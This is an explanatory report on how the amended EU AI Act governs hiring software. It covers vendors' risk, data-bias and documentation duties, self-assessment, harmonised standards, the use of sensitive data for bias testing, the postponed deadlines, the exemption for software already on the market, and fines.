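Suppose the vendor of the call centre's ranking software wants to sell a new version in France once the rules apply. Most of the vendor's duties appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act.

The vendor first has to classify the software. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which includes selecting job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits. Software that performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares material for an assessment is exempt, unless it profiles people, for instance by predicting how well they will work. A tool that ranks job applicants therefore almost certainly counts as high-risk. A parser that only extracts dates from CVs might not, even though misreading foreign dates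 can screen out immigrants. Its developer would have to document why the parser is exempt and register it. The European Commission had until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines on such cases, but in August Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, was still advising companies to study a draft.

Article 9 requires the vendor to have a risk management system, through which it identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the sale, the vendor must test the software against measures and thresholds it defined in advance. This prevents it from picking a flattering measure after seeing the results, but it still chooses the threshold. Article 9 covers only risks that better design or information can reasonably reduce, so the vendor would not have to do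 anything about managers who drive mothers out by changing their shifts.

Article 10 contains the most specific duties on bias. The vendor must record its assumptions about what its data measure, such as that "stayed for a year" stands in for "good employee". It must examine the data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, take steps to prevent and reduce them, and identify gaps such as the missing records of rejected applicants. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the tool will assess and suit the setting where employers will use it, so records of American warehouse workers would be hard to defend for a tool used in a French call centre.

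Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the vendor must keep for ten years after the software goes on sale. Article 12 requires the software to log its operation automatically. The vendor and the employer must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the logs may no longer exist if an applicant first suspects discrimination a year later.

Article 13 requires the instructions for employers to state the tool's accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the tool so that people can understand its scores, override them and stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on them too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. If the software keeps learning after the sale, the vendor must also guard against feedback loops, such as when a tool recommends few older applicants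 and then learns from a workforce with few older people in it.

The vendor then carries out the conformity assessment in Article 43, signs a declaration of conformity under Article 47, adds the CE mark under Article 48 and registers the software in an EU database under Article 49. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Article 72 requires the vendor to monitor how the software performs after the sale. Article 20 requires a vendor that has reason to think its software breaks the rules to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the software immediately and tell the employers who use it. Article 73 requires the vendor to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 26 requires the employer to appoint trained people with the authority to oversee the software, to tell applicants that it is used, and to suspend it and alert the vendor and the authorities if it appears to endanger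 people's rights.

As written, these duties cover all four steps in preventing bias, from detecting a disparity to checking the fix. The weakest duty is probably the employer's monitoring, because the employer bases it on the vendor's instructions. If those instructions don't tell the call centre to compare selection rates between groups, it may never do so.

The Act also deals with hiring systems assembled from several companies' components. Article 25 requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. Since the July amendment, breaking this duty can lead to a fine. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants can itself become the provider, with all the duties that follow. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help with documentation and testing, unless it had clearly specified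 that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer would have to meet its duties without the knowledge of the model that a provider would usually have.

### Who checks the developer

Developers of hiring software assess its compliance with the AI Act themselves, and no outsider has to test the tool before it goes on sale. Article 43 prescribes this "internal control" for every category in Annex III except biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

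EU law requires outside checks in two situations. A provider of biometric software, such as remote face recognition, must use an independent assessor, called a notified body, if it hasn't fully applied the relevant technical standards or if none exist. AI in products such as medical devices needs an outside check if the existing rules for the product require one. Notified bodies may not sell consultancy that could compromise their judgment, but a biometrics company can usually choose which one to use, just as employers in New York choose their auditors.

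New York requires an outside auditor but no particular result, while the EU's AI Act sets requirements and lets the vendor decide whether it has met them. The EU is stricter with the largest online platforms, which must pay for independent audits under the Digital Services Act. Self-assessment under the AI Act still holds vendors to account more than a voluntary internal audit does, because national authorities can later demand a vendor's documentation and order corrections, but this depends on the authorities having enough staff to check.

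The Commission could extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new act of parliament. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, it would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. More outside assessment might add less than it seems to. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the vendor's quality management system and technical documentation. It could catch a vendor that had skipped its bias tests, but would struggle to reject one that had set itself a lenient threshold, because the Act sets no maximum disparity.

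### Who decides how much bias is too much

The EU leaves much of this detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that each published standard accurately reflects the Act and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that meets a listed standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

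Standards are voluntary, but without one a vendor has to guess which measures against bias count as "appropriate", and an authority may later disagree. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, became applicable on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced it five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286 helps companies comply with Article 17, on quality management, according to EVS, the Estonian standards body. It doesn't specify how to examine data for bias under Article 10. Other standards are further behind. One on cybersecurity reached consultation only in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

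There are good reasons not to write a numerical threshold into the Act. No single measure suits both hiring tools and fraud models, and a fixed ratio would produce many false alarms for small groups. Experts can also revise a standard more easily than legislators can amend a law. The Commission keeps some control because Article 41 lets it write its own specifications if the standards arrive late or don't adequately protect fundamental rights.

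Deciding how much inequality to accept is a political choice, but standards committees aren't elected. On November 27, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman took up the case after a complainant questioned the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee.

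The hurry may make this worse, because the two bodies decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. If an equality group pointed out that a draft allowed vendors to pool results across jobs, the first version could still be published with that flaw and receive a presumption of conformity. The American standard for DNA software, which had no such legal force, shows how little a vaguely worded standard can require.

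It is probably best for standards bodies to specify how to measure bias and for legislators and courts to decide how much is acceptable. A standard that required separate results for each type of job would be useful even without a pass mark. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, so an applicant could still sue for indirect discrimination over a tool that met every standard.

### Testing for bias under privacy law

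Testing for bias requires data on people's traits, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids companies to process data on race, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. A company that respects the ban may therefore never discover that its software discriminates. The ban does not cover sex or age, so testing for bias against women or older applicants is legally simpler.

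The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, replacing that exception with a broader one in a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and developers and users of other AI. The call centre could therefore test the software on its own applicants instead of relying on the vendor.

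The Commission had proposed a looser test for when companies could use such data. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing it only where strictly necessary, according to National Law Review, and legislators restored that condition, as the law firm Cooley explains. Article 4a also imposes these safeguards:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
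- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company records why it needed sensitive data.

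Two of these safeguards could hinder good testing. The ban on sharing makes it hard for the call centre to send applicants' ethnicity to the vendor or an outside auditor. The call centre could calculate the selection rates itself and send only the totals, but the vendor might need individual records to find the cause of a disparity. The deletion rule makes it harder to check that a correction lasts. Amsterdam's welfare model developed a new bias after the city corrected the first one, and a company that had deleted its data would need to collect more before it could detect a new bias like this.

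A company that is allowed to use the data may also have too little of it. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the call centre, 5% of them belong to an ethnic minority, and 40% of those answer a voluntary question about ethnicity. The call centre then has data on 20 minority applicants, too few to detect anything but a very large disparity.

Article 4a doesn't require anyone to test for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. Article 10 will require developers of hiring software to test from December 2027, but they can already use sensitive data to prepare. Testing remains optional for most other AI.

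### Why the EU postponed the rules

The amendment, in force since July 27, postponed the high-risk rules. It moved the duties for the stand-alone systems in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. In the amendment, the European Union explains that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Starting on time would therefore have cost companies more than expected. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, and notes that the delay doesn't reduce the cost of complying. The upper figure is modest for a successful vendor, since it comes to about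 €135 per client when spread over 300 clients.

Opponents want the Act enforced in full, and in November civil society groups urged EU leaders to back this (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their case is stronger for hiring software than for biometrics. Without standards, a biometrics company has to find a notified body, and a shortage of those could keep it off the market. A hiring vendor can assess itself with or without standards, and Article 17 already requires companies that don't use standards to document how else they will comply. Vendors could have used the Act's general wording to start examining their data for bias in August 2026.

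They would have faced uncertainty, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the same words differently. But the EU could have dealt with that by postponing fines while keeping the duty to test. Instead, applicants whom these tests might have protected will wait another 16 months for them.

### Software already on the market

Some applicants may wait much longer. Under Article 111, high-risk software that is on the market before December 2, 2027 falls under the new rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can go on selling the same design to new customers for years. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but there is no final deadline for those that private employers use.

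This exemption gives vendors a reason to release products before the deadline and, worse, a reason to leave them unchanged afterwards. Suppose a vendor finds in 2028 that its older software has an impact ratio of 0.76 for women. Redesigning the model might count as a significant change and trigger every duty from risk management to registration, whereas leaving it biased would not. Discrimination law still gives the vendor's clients a reason to demand a fix, and few software companies can leave a product unchanged for long, but the exemption can still discourage improvements.

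It is also unclear what counts as the same model. The vendor pymetrics trained a new model for most client roles. Authorities could treat each model as a new system or all of them as copies of one existing product, and the second reading would exempt far more software.

### Rights assessments, explanations and complaints

Some organisations will have to assess a system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm those groups could suffer, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They must then send the results to the national authority. An ordinary private employer such as the call centre is exempt.

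Under this rule, the Dutch benefits office would have had to assess its fraud model before using it and send the results to an outside authority, but the authority wouldn't have had to approve the model. The amendment also lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments, which saves work but may carry over the blind spots in those assessments.

A rejected applicant will be able to ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendment didn't change that date. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether an applicant can use it before then.

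The GDPR already offers some protection through Article 22, which generally forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects from being made by software alone. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents, but that person can usually still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. An employer might try to avoid the rule by having a recruiter click "approve" on every rejection. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *SCHUFA* (2023), ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring score when recruiters look only at the twenty top-scoring applicants. Like Colorado's appeals, these rights help individuals but do little to reveal a disparity between groups.

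Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority under Article 85. The Act doesn't provide compensation, so an applicant who wants damages must use other laws. Article 77 may be the most useful provision for such a case, because it lets public bodies that enforce discrimination law obtain a vendor's documentation through the market surveillance authority. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* couldn't get the vendor's bias tests, but a European equality body might get equivalent tests by asking for them, as long as it needs them for its work.

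Breaching the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned uses of AI, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets, for breaches of the high-risk duties but not for banned uses. For a vendor with 500 employees and €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties fell from €15 million to €3 million.

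National authorities will supervise most hiring software, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as a hiring tool OpenAI might sell based on its own model. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the office can carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues.

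### What applies today

Several rules that affect hiring are already in force, including a ban on most software that infers people's emotions at work, but the rules that would require vendors to look for bias have not taken effect.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on fully automated decisions | May 25, 2018 |
| Ban on most emotion recognition at work | February 2, 2025 |
| Broader permission to use sensitive data for bias testing | July 27, 2026 |
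| Right to an explanation | August 2, 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for hiring, credit and benefits software | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk duties for existing systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The high-risk regime therefore has no enforcement record. No authority has yet fined a vendor for failing to examine its data for bias, or had to decide whether a vendor's chosen threshold was acceptable.
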